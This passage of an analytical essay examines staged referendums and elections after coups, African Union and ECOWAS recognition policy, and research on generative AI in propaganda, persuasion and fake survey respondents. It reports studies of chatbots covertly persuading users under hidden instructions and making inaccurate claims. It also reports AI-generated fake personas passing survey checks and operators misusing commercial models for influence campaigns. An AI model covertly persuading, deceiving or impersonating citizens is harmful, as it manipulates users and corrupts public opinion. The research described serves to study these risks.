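The ballot can leave out the option that opponents want. In February 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament of Crimea, then under Ukrainian control. In a hastily arranged referendum on 16 March, voters could choose to join Russia or to restore Crimea's 1992 constitution, which gave the region much more autonomy within Ukraine, but they could not vote to keep things as they were. The ballot can also combine several decisions. In September 1980 Chileans voted on a constitution whose temporary articles gave Pinochet eight more years as president, so nobody could accept the constitution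 and reject him. A ruler can also ask voters to let him write a constitution before they have seen it, as Louis-Napoléon did in France.

A junta can influence a presidential election by controlling who may stand. Gabon's new rules excluded anyone over 70, which ruled out Albert Ondo Ossa, the main opposition candidate in 2023. General Brice Oligui Nguema, who had led the coup, was free to stand. Guinea's junta had promised that its members would not run, but the constitution that voters approved in September 2025 dropped the ban. It also required candidates to live in the country, which excluded the exiled opposition leader Cellou Dalein Diallo. General Mamady Doumbouya, the junta's leader, then ran without facing his strongest rivals.

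During the campaign, opponents often face arrest or cannot reach voters. In 1851, French authorities put 32 departments under martial law and distributed printed "yes" ballots, while opponents had to find their own. Chile's junta had banned political parties and refused the opposition television time. Before Egypt's constitutional referendum of January 2014, police arrested activists for putting up posters calling for a no vote, and the government had just declared the Muslim Brotherhood a terrorist organisation. Mali's 2023 campaign was freer, and some politicians and influential imams openly called for a no vote.

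These are the official results, with the winning side's share of all registered voters calculated from them:

| Vote | Winning share | Turnout | Share of registered voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, December 1851 | 92% | About 82% | About 75% |
| Chile, September 1980 | 67% | Unknown, no voter roll | Unknown |
| Egypt, January 2014 | 98.1% | 38.6% | 38% |
| Crimea, March 2014 | 96.8% | 83.1% | 80% |
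| Mali, June 2023 | 96.9% | 38.2% | 37% |
| Gabon, April 2025 | 94.9% | About 70% | 66% |
| Guinea, December 2025 | 86.7% | About 81% | 70% |

The last column is more informative than the first, because opponents of a staged vote often stay at home, which gives organisers most reason to inflate turnout. In Mali a network of domestic observers estimated turnout at 28 percent, which would mean that the official count included more than 800,000 ballots that nobody cast. Egypt's official turnout was more believable because it was embarrassing for the authorities, with 20 million yes votes compared with the 22 million signatures that Tamarod had claimed for its petition against Morsi six months earlier. When Sisi stood for president that May, the authorities added a third day of voting to raise turnout.

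Chile's figure is the hardest to assess. The junta had destroyed the electoral rolls, so officials relied only on ink on voters' thumbs to prevent double voting. They also counted blank ballots as yes votes. The sociologist Eduardo Hamuy sent observers to polling stations in Santiago, and they reported many irregularities. With no roll to compare the ballots against, nobody can say whether Pinochet would have won an honest count.

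In Crimea, Yevgeny Bobrov of the Russian president's human rights council reported estimates that only 30 to 50 percent of voters took part and that 50 to 60 percent of those chose Russia. That would put the winning side at 15 to 30 percent of registered voters, instead of the 80 percent implied by the official result. The council later said the report gave his personal opinion. But in a Pew Research Center poll in April 2014, 91 percent of Crimeans called the vote free and fair. Some were probably afraid to say otherwise with Russian troops present, but fear is unlikely to explain most of that number. Joining Russia probably had majority support by then, but much less than the official result implied. Russia calls the vote an act of self-determination. The UN General Assembly voted by 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, that it had no validity.

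Louis-Napoléon and Oligui would probably have won fair votes too. Louis-Napoléon had won 74 percent of the vote in the free election of 1848, and many Gabonese had celebrated the end of the Bongo family's 55 years in power. Guinea's result is more doubtful. Amani Africa's *Consideration of the situation in Guinea* (2026) reports that the African Union's observers found the election "peaceful, orderly and credible", but there were only 62 of them. According to Africanews' *Guinea* (2026), opposition candidates alleged widespread irregularities and a civil society group called the vote a "charade".

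### Why some coup leaders hold elections and others don't

In *Electoral Reversals*, an early draft of a later study, Goemans and Marinov (2011) found that competitive elections followed within five years after 25 percent of successful coups between 1960 and 1990, and after 74 percent between 1991 and 2004. They attribute the increase to Western governments, which began tying aid to elections after the Soviet Union collapsed. During the Cold War, aid made no difference to how soon elections followed a coup, but afterward the countries most dependent on Western aid held them soonest.

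In the model, a coup succeeds with probability α. A successful plotter who refuses to hold elections keeps power, which is worth 1, with probability β and otherwise gets nothing. Holding elections instead produces the policy the typical voter wants, which is worth t to the plotter. Elections are the better choice if t is greater than β. A coup is worth attempting if α times the larger of β and t is greater than s, the value of leaving the government alone.

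Suppose α is 0.5, t is 0.5 and s is 0.3. If β is 0.8, the plotter expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from a coup and launches it, intending never to hold elections. If donors threaten to cut off aid and β falls to 0.4, elections become the better choice after a coup. But the coup is now worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, less than s, so the plotter does not launch it. The same pressure produces more elections after coups and fewer coups, as Goemans and Marinov found.

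The model's weak point is t, because it assumes that voters decide the election and that the plotter gives up some control by holding one. If the plotter can stand and control the candidates and the campaign, the election might be worth 0.75 and the coup 0.375, which makes the coup attractive again. Goemans and Marinov found that the coup leader was out of power after 76 percent of the post-Cold War elections they could check, so their assumption was reasonable for that period. But they counted an election as competitive if opposition parties could legally run, there was more than one candidate and the leader's office was at stake. The elections in Gabon and Guinea would probably meet those criteria.

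The published version, *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans 2013), concludes that coups since 1991 have been far less harmful to democracy than earlier ones. After soldiers overthrew Mali's government in March 2012, a Monkey Cage piece, also titled *Coups and Democracy* (2012), cited this research as grounds for some optimism. Mali elected Keïta the next year, but a coup removed him in 2020. Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Are coups good for democracy?*, where they find that coups against dictators sometimes lead to democracy but more often to a new dictatorship and more repression.

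Grewal and Kureshi studied military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014 and found that leaders who overthrow an elected government are less likely to hold elections than those who overthrow a dictator, unless they have ties to US military aid. Leaders who remove an elected president have already rejected the voters' choice, and the voters might make it again. They also can't offer people a vote they never had, as an officer who topples a dictator can. Grewal and Kureshi trace the pattern through Nigeria, where the officers who took power in 1983 held no election, and Egypt, where the army had its American aid to protect.

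The recent African coups fit this pattern fairly well. The juntas in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger overthrew elected presidents, broke with Western donors and have held no presidential elections. Gabon's officers removed a dynasty, and Guinea's removed Alpha Condé, who had changed the constitution to win a third term. But Condé and Mali's president, Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, had both won disputed elections, so whether either counts as an elected leader is partly a matter of judgement.

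### Ruling without the vote

Mali's referendum was supposed to lead to a presidential election in February 2024. In September 2023 the government postponed the election, citing the new constitution, the voter lists and a dispute with Idemia, a French company that had handled some of the voter data, according to Cameroon Tribune's *Mali : la présidentielle reportée*. The officers had originally announced an 18-month transition. Six years after the coup there was still no date for elections, according to Journal du Mali's *Six ans après, ce que la transition a changé* (2026). In Burkina Faso, Traoré promised elections for 2024, then extended his rule to 2029, and in April 2026 he told Burkinabè on television that they must "forget" about democracy, according to Arab News' *Burkina junta chief says country must ‘forget’ democracy* (2026).

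The juntas in Burkina Faso and Mali have relied on conferences rather than popular votes to extend their rule. In May 2024, delegates in Ouagadougou approved five more years for Traoré in a single day. In Mali, a national consultation in 2025 recommended a five-year term for Goïta, and a legislature appointed by the junta made it renewable without an election. The main parties stayed away from these meetings, which the juntas describe as the voice of the nation. A conference produces no turnout figure or count of votes against, so rival officers learn much less about a junta's support from it than from a weak election result.

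Rallies partly take the place of a vote. Thousands of mostly young people celebrated the fifth anniversary of Goïta's inauguration at a sports hall in Bamako on 7 June 2026. Alwihda Info's *Cinq ans de transition au Mali* (2026) covered the event in glowing terms. Traoré has proclaimed a "Popular Progressive Revolution" in Sankara's name, and a revolution, unlike a transition, has no end date. Goemans and Marinov's model suggests a simpler reason both men can do without a vote. Russia does not ask for elections, so losing Western aid lowers β much less than it would have in the 1990s.

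Other juntas still offer excuses for delaying elections. Soldiers in Guinea-Bissau seized power on 26 November 2025, three days after an election and before officials had announced the result. The opposition candidate, Fernando Dias, accused the ousted president of staging the coup to avoid defeat. The junta promised a one-year transition, but on the coup's first anniversary it postponed elections to November 2028. It said in its decree that a vote without proper preparation could damage "public confidence in the process" (ABC News, *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028*, 2026).

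### Rules for refusing recognition

The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, in force since 2012, is the most ambitious attempt to deny coup leaders these benefits. Article 25 requires the union's Peace and Security Council to suspend a member state after an unconstitutional change of government if diplomacy fails. Article 25(4) bars the perpetrators from standing in the elections that restore democracy and from holding any position of political responsibility. In the model, this keeps t low, because plotters barred from standing cannot control the result for their own benefit.

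ECOWAS can also suspend members and has imposed economic sanctions. In January 2022 it closed its members' borders with Mali and froze the state's assets. It lifted most of these measures six months later, when the junta offered a timetable for elections. The junta held the 2023 referendum under that timetable, then postponed the elections. ECOWAS lost most of this leverage when the three Sahel juntas left the bloc.

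The African Union usually suspends countries after a coup, though it did not suspend Chad in 2021, when the army installed the dead president's son in place of his constitutional successor. It has been much less willing to enforce the ban on standing. Amani Africa describes how this changed over time:

- In June 2014 the council readmitted Egypt after Sisi's election, but stated that its decision was not a precedent.
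- In April 2025 it readmitted Gabon after Oligui's election and left out that caveat.
- In January 2026 it readmitted Guinea. The African Union's *Communiqué* (2026) congratulates Doumbouya and cites Article 26 of the charter, on lifting sanctions, but does not mention Article 25(4).

ECOWAS also lifted its remaining sanctions on Guinea. It said the election and inauguration had legitimised the government, according to China Daily's *ECOWAS lifts Guinea sanctions following presidential election*.

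One argument for readmitting these countries is that a suspension that never ends gives the African Union nothing to offer a junta in return for a constitution, a fixed term and legislative elections, all of which are better than Mali's open-ended transition. But Amani Africa argues that officers elsewhere will conclude that a coup followed by a well-managed election leads to recognition, and that seems right. The organization suggests that the council at least repeat the 2014 caveat. This would be easy but would probably achieve little, since the council ignored the caveat as soon as a similar case came up.

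The juntas' supporters are largely right that the African Union and ECOWAS treat soldiers more harshly than civilian presidents. Neither organization suspended Guinea when Condé removed the obstacle to his third term in 2020, but both did so within days when soldiers overthrew him the next year.

The charter itself has no such double standard, since Article 23 lists, alongside coups, any change to a constitution that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government". So the council could have acted against Condé. But the wording is vague, and a change approved by a referendum or a court is harder to condemn than a coup, which gives cautious diplomats a reason to do nothing. *Presidential term limits and the African Union* argues that the union should monitor such amendments more actively, and proposes principles for judging them.

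But the failure to punish Condé is a poor argument for accepting Doumbouya, who went on to drop the ban on his own candidacy and give himself a seven-year term that he can renew once. Consistency would mean enforcing both rules, but presidents make these decisions, and some of them have benefited from weak term limits. In 2015 ECOWAS leaders considered limiting all their presidents to two terms, but dropped the idea after Gambia and Togo objected.

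## What generative AI changes: cost, persuasion and fake people

Generative AI can now do some of the work of writing praise, arguing with doubters and signing petitions. It can write articles for almost nothing, argue better than professionals when people agree to listen, and pose as thousands of different citizens. But it mostly can't supply an audience, which limits how useful its other abilities are.

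### What a fee buys

The Company, the Russian network whose price list leaked, spent an estimated $175,000 to $490,000 on about 700 articles. AI could write them for far less. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and a 1,000-word article takes about 1,300 tokens, so 700 of them would take a little over 900,000. Developers charge less than $100 per million tokens for most of their models. Even at that price, a model that used ten times as many tokens to plan and redraft would write all 700 articles for about $930, roughly half a percent of the lowest estimate of what the Company paid. A cheap model writing a single draft of each article could do it for a few dollars.

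The Company couldn't have saved the difference, because most of each fee paid for placement in an outlet that readers already knew. Africa Confidential reports that payments to influencers depended on the platform's reach and ranged from $200 or $300 a story to $500 or more. Ephrem Yalike, the Central African journalist who worked for the Russians, got $50 an article. If other writers earned about the same, writing made up 7 to 20 percent of each fee, and getting the text for free would have saved the Company about $35,000.

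The best-known campaign before generative AI had a similar pattern. At its height in 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week aimed at Americans, or about two and a half per person, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Most of the team's time presumably went to other work, such as running the 470 pages, accounts and groups that carried the material.

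Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly.org, a site that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian propaganda operation, as it switched to AI. Until 20 September 2023 its operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. After that date they had an OpenAI model rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the model sometimes left traces of its instructions in the text. One article included a note that it "favors Republicans and Trump". The operators also had AI score articles for importance, probably to help choose which to use.

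Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months beforehand, on a wider range of topics. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim, by similar amounts, and readers found the site equally credible.

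The operators may have changed other things at the same time. DCWeekly had no writers for AI to replace, and copying articles was already free. AI let the operators give mainstream articles their own slant, which they could not do by copying.

The site's daily articles were mainly a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories. The most successful claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of the US Congress repeated it. After the BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023, several similar sites soon appeared. AI made it easier to build a plausible outlet and replace it once exposed, but the yacht story still needed real people to spread it.

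C. Shawn Eib, who runs investigations at the disinformation detection firm Alethea, told Axios that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence operations as a service (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

### Persuading people who have agreed to talk

AI is more persuasive in conversation than in an article. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments on this, with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model instructed to argue for one side. A control group had no persuasive chat. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average chat lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

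The average chat moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side. This is the change in the average rating, not the share of people who switched sides, so it isn't comparable with the persuasion rates economists calculate for broadcasters. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A chat was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after chats with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

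The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. Telling a model to provide plenty of information made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Giving it personal details about the participant added less than one point. But the extra information was often wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to provide information, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, because a model explicitly told to make things up was no more convincing.

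Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make small models more persuasive. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a free model small enough to run on a good laptop, draft at least twelve replies at a time, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade. Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as GPT-4o's at the time. Someone banned by OpenAI could therefore do nearly as well with a free model.

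*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change support for candidates rather than policies. More than 2,000 Americans each talked for about six minutes with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points. Americans probably moved less because nearly all of them already had a firm opinion of Trump.

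Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI against people who were good at persuasion and had money riding on the result. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Here is how far each group moved the other person's opinion, compared with a chat about something non-political:

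| Persuader | Shift in points on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI restricted to human speed and message length | About the same as the coached debaters |
| AI | About 13 |

The sixth row suggests why AI won. It normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the restriction and 12 with it. Participants were bad at spotting false claims, and they were barely more likely to think a persuader was a liar when it made many inaccurate claims than when it made few.

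The effects had mostly worn off when the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A campaign would have to keep talking to people if it needed their opinions to hold, but not if it needed them for only a week.

AI can also persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a study of 14,779 people, chatting with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no sign that the chats that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. So an organiser could perhaps use AI to collect real signatures from people whose views had hardly changed. Checking the names on the petition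 would not reveal this, because the signers exist and did sign.

### Persuading people who haven't

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a conversation and made sure it was about politics. Lin's participants even knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside experiments, a ruler or party has to persuade people who are not paid to listen and would rather be doing something else.

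Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much this matters. They built a chatbot like the commercial ones and recruited American voters, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

- The first group had an ordinary chatbot.
- The second had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only when the conversation offered a natural opening.
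- The third had the ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, one chat in which it openly argued against their view.

The single open chat moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034, about a tenth as much. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the open chat would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion would have shifted it by one point, too little to tell apart from chance.

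The hidden instructions caused only about half of the second group to hear an argument from the assigned side. If that were the only problem, the effect should have been about 0.18, half of the open chat's 0.36. Instead it was 0.034, or about 0.07 for each person who heard an argument, a fifth of the open chat's effect. The rest of the loss happened within the conversations. The typical hidden argument was 54 words long, a quarter of the length of the open one, and the user had come to talk about something else.

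After five weeks, the chatbot had raised basic income with only a third of the second group, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even so, 40 percent of the group never came across the subject. Members whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to raise it heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

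The second group was also slightly more likely than the first to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Suspicion of bias could therefore make a chatbot less persuasive as well as drive customers away. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people were harder to persuade when they thought the model was politically biased.

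The results may not apply everywhere. Few Americans have strong feelings about basic income, so their opinions on it were easy to change, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Both should have made the effect larger than it would be in real life. But the researchers also deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained and did not train the model specifically to persuade, as a determined company or government might. Users who dislike a biased chatbot also cannot switch where no other is available.

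People rarely bring up politics with chatbots on their own. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and one in ten thousand asked for a voting recommendation.

### Fake respondents, commenters and crowds

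Fake people can be useful without persuading anyone, because they make a view look more common than it is.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that fills in online surveys as a fictional person whose character stays consistent across answers. It passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, as well as "reverse shibboleths", questions meant to catch machines that answer too well. Westwood estimated that each survey cost about five cents and that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

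The numbers are so small because the race was close. If 505 people in a poll prefer one candidate and 495 the other, eleven fake respondents put the second candidate ahead. The same eleven would make no visible difference to a poll in which 70 percent supported the ruler. A government can also invent a flattering poll, or pay a pollster to, without AI. Fake respondents would be more useful for corrupting a poll that somebody else runs and the public trusts. They would not affect surveys like Afrobarometer's, in which interviewers meet people face to face.

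Westwood has shown that this fraud is possible and cheap, but not how common it is, and researchers disagree about whether anyone is doing it on a large scale. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the case and confuses several different risks. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply. One of these critics, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, which recruited the participants for many of these experiments, and Rothschild used to advise the company. Gordon also helped write a study that found no sign yet of chatbots infiltrating online surveys, as Retraction Watch reports in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher not involved in the study, called it rigorous but thought that coordinated fraud by humans was a broader problem.

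Public consultations are easier to flood, because regulators usually let anyone comment without proving who they are. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old student had used ordinary software to submit another 7.7 million opposing the repeal.

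None of that needed generative AI, but the comments were easy to recognise as copies once somebody looked. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments received. People he tested on a sample identified the machine-written ones about half the time, about as well as guessing. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew the comments.

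Varied wording also seems to affect how readers judge a campaign. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) compares two ways of repeating false stories from American disinformation campaigns. Some participants saw the same message repeated word for word, like the "copypasta" that campaigners have posted for years, and others saw it rephrased many times by ChatGPT. The rephrased messages made participants think that more people agreed with the story, while the copied ones did not. Neither made participants clearly more likely to believe the story themselves, but the impression that others agree could be enough for someone staging a takeover.

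Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect the next step to be swarms of AI accounts. Each account would keep its own identity and memory. With little human help, the accounts would work towards a shared goal, vary their tone and adjust to people's reactions. The paper calls the result "synthetic consensus", an appearance of agreement that one operator creates across many separate communities. Newton (2026), in *Malicious AI swarms could hijack democracy*, reports the researchers' argument that the independence of different voices collapses when one operator can speak through thousands of false identities.

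This is a forecast, but it follows fairly directly from abilities that AI agents already have. The hard part for a swarm's operator is probably getting the accounts past the platforms' checks and persuading real users to follow them. Schroeder and colleagues recommend making both harder.

### What developers have caught

Companies that run chatbots can see influence operations before the public does, because operators use the chatbots to plan them and write the material. The companies' reports describe a lot of activity that usually reached few readers.

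Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations and rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (material that stays within a single community on one platform) to six. Two commercial operations rated only a two. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 accounts that commented on their articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting the same story with opposite slants for different countries. At LKM's own prices, placing that many articles in real outlets would have cost at least $2.2 million. Most of the articles drew little visible reaction from real readers.

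The other was a platform that an Istanbul firm, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, built with Claude's help and aimed at Malaysia. It used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 constituencies and managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. Users could set the number of artificial views for a post, and Anthropic saw a request for one million on the prime minister's account. The firm also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. The firm's dashboards recorded millions of views, but nobody outside the firm has checked those figures.

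A Russian operation in the Central African Republic rated a four because it had a radio station. A Russian speaker in Bangui used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner Group had set up. Anthropic links the operator to Politology, which seems to be another name for the Company. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and helped score staff articles and recommend dismissals. Claude refused when the operator wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

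Anthropic found the widest real audiences when state media distributed the material. Staff and contractors of Russian outlets used Claude as a sub-editor, and some of Claude's text went out on air. But one post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output got about 2,000 views on Telegram, so even distribution by state media did not guarantee a large audience.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian-linked campaign in which some posts got tens of thousands of views and others from the same AI-written batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the difference lay mainly in how popular the posting accounts already were. It also banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user was editing reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. The operations involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. ChatGPT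 had refused the user's request to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it. A well-funded state with access to AI still employed hundreds of people, which suggests that much of the work was not writing.

In one of the smaller cases of manufactured opinion, Chinese operatives used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, then had it write an article saying that the game had met widespread backlash, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025).

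These reports probably make AI campaigns look less effective than they are. Developers often catch an operation while its operators are still building it, so it has few readers partly because the developer stopped it. Developers also can't see people who run free models on their own computers. Anthropic told Axios for *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some users had moved to such models after it made Claude harder to misuse. Mali's government made this switch with a surveillance platform. Developers also have their own interests. OpenAI, for example, has a great deal at stake in the debate covered by its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

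### The case for not panicking

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, are among the best-known sceptics. They argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), written with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, that fears about generative AI were overblown, and they extended the argument to elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025).

The sceptics argue that more misinformation will have little effect, because people already have far more of it available than they want to read, and most give their attention to familiar sources. The 8,913 articles that hardly anyone reacted to fit this very well. The sceptics also doubt that better-made falsehoods matter much, since a propagandist could always write a plausible lie or give a real photograph a false caption. DCWeekly's articles were indeed no more persuasive after the switch to AI. They also expect little from messages tailored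 to each reader, and in the 2025 experiments personal details added less than a point.

Their doubts about persuasion itself have held up less well. The experiments found effects several times larger than those in most earlier research on political advertising, against expert competition, and traces remained months later. The earlier effects were tiny, so it had been reasonable to expect the same from AI. Simon seems to accept the new findings. In September 2026 he called AI a "worryingly-good persuader" in the title of an essay for Transformer, but still advised readers not to panic yet. Velez and colleagues' field experiment then gave the sceptics their strongest evidence so far, by showing that most of this persuasive power never reaches anyone in ordinary use.

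The argument from attention is weaker where the operator already has an audience. A government with the only national television channel, or a radio station most people listen to, doesn't have to compete for attention as LKM's fake sites did. AI makes the station cheaper to run and lets a small staff fill more airtime.

That argument is also mainly about whether people will believe false things, which many users of AI propaganda do not seem to be aiming for. Another study called *Generative Propaganda* is based on interviews with influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India, and with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in India and Taiwan. It found that deception was neither the main purpose nor the main effect of AI material. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because this lowered their legal risk. The song in which a fake R. Kelly praises Traoré works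 in much the same way.

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from Britain and the United States. Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that machine-written text had become more common in real disinformation since ChatGPT's release, with different patterns across languages and platforms. They note that some scholars worry most about "longtail" contexts, which get less attention from researchers and platforms. The Central African Republic is probably one of these. Researchers have run several careful experiments on how chatbots affect Americans' views of basic income, but apparently none on what Radio Lengo Songo's listeners came to believe.

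## Whether cheap manufactured support makes power grabs easier

AI can write praise for a junta and invent people to repeat it for almost nothing, so it may seem obvious that seizing power has become easier. But the argument needs five premises, and some are much stronger than others:

1. Anyone who seizes power needs other people to cooperate, or at least not to resist.
2. People cooperate partly because they think that others support the seizure.
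3. Faking that support used to be expensive.
4. AI makes it cheap.
5. The people whose cooperation matters don't allow for this, so they mistake fake support for real support.

So far, people have needed the cooperation of others to seize or keep power. Even Montesinos had to buy the cooperation he needed in Peru. Sufficiently advanced AI could remove that need, which would be a much bigger change than cheap propaganda.

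If Singh is right that officers act on what they expect other officers to do, the second premise is true mainly of support inside the army. In that case, a plotter would usually gain more by giving officers one false belief about the presidential guard than by inventing thousands of civilian supporters.

The third claim is only partly true. Sameh Seif el-Yazal paid nothing to say on CNN that 33 million Egyptians had marched. The large sums mostly bought access to audiences, as they did for Montesinos and the Company.

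AI has removed most of the cost of producing text and, more recently, footage of crowds. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) covers a series of such fakes. Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (November 2026) examined one that showed people marching with Union Jacks and St George's Cross flags, and found visual glitches typical of AI. Better software will remove the glitches, but a march has a place and a date, so an officer stationed in the capital can go and look, or telephone someone who can. The fourth premise therefore holds for material that people see only on a screen, and the argument depends mostly on the fifth.

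### How much an officer should discount

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the public broadly supports a takeover, and then sees a flood of posts supporting it. Such a flood is 90 percent likely if support is broad. If fakes are expensive, it is only 20 percent likely when support is missing, because few plotters without real support can produce one.

Of 1,000 hypothetical countries in this position, 300 have broad support, and 270 of those produce a flood of apparent support. Of the 700 without broad support, 140 also produce a flood. Since 270 of the 410 floods reflect real support, an officer who sees one should now think it about 66 percent likely that support is broad.

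If AI makes fakes cheap, a flood might be 80 percent likely even without real support. Then 560 of the 700 countries produce one, real support accounts for only 270 of 830 floods, and the officer's belief should rise from 30 percent to just 33 percent. The same method gives the officer's belief when no flood appears, and the average belief that each kind of plotter can expect:

| | Fakes are expensive | Fakes are cheap |
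|---|---|---|
| Officer's belief after a flood | 66% | 33% |
| Officer's belief after no flood | 5% | 18% |
| Average belief if support is real | 60% | 31% |
| Average belief if support is missing | 17% | 30% |

Cheap fakes hurt popular plotters most, because these plotters can no longer prove that they are popular. Unpopular plotters do better on average, but only because the officer learns nothing from apparent support and goes back to thinking there is a roughly 30 percent chance that the plotter is popular. If the officer will act only when that belief is above 50 percent, an unpopular plotter succeeds one time in five when fakes are expensive and never when they are cheap. So if officers properly discount support that may be fake, cheap fakes make this sort of coup harder.

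The danger is that officers may still underestimate how easily support can be faked. Suppose unpopular plotters can produce a flood of apparent support 80 percent of the time, but an officer assumes the old figure of 20 percent. A flood then raises the officer's belief that the plotters are popular to 66 percent, and unpopular plotters succeed four times in five. The officer's belief passes 50 percent whenever they assume a figure below 39 percent, which is about half the true rate.

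An officer can also overestimate public support by counting one operator many times, which is the main worry about AI swarms. A petition, a poll and a trending hashtag may each be very weak evidence, with a 90 percent chance of appearing if support is broad and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. But if an officer sees eight such signs and treats them as independent, their belief that support is broad rises from 30 percent to 52 percent. If one person is behind all eight, it should rise only to about 33 percent.

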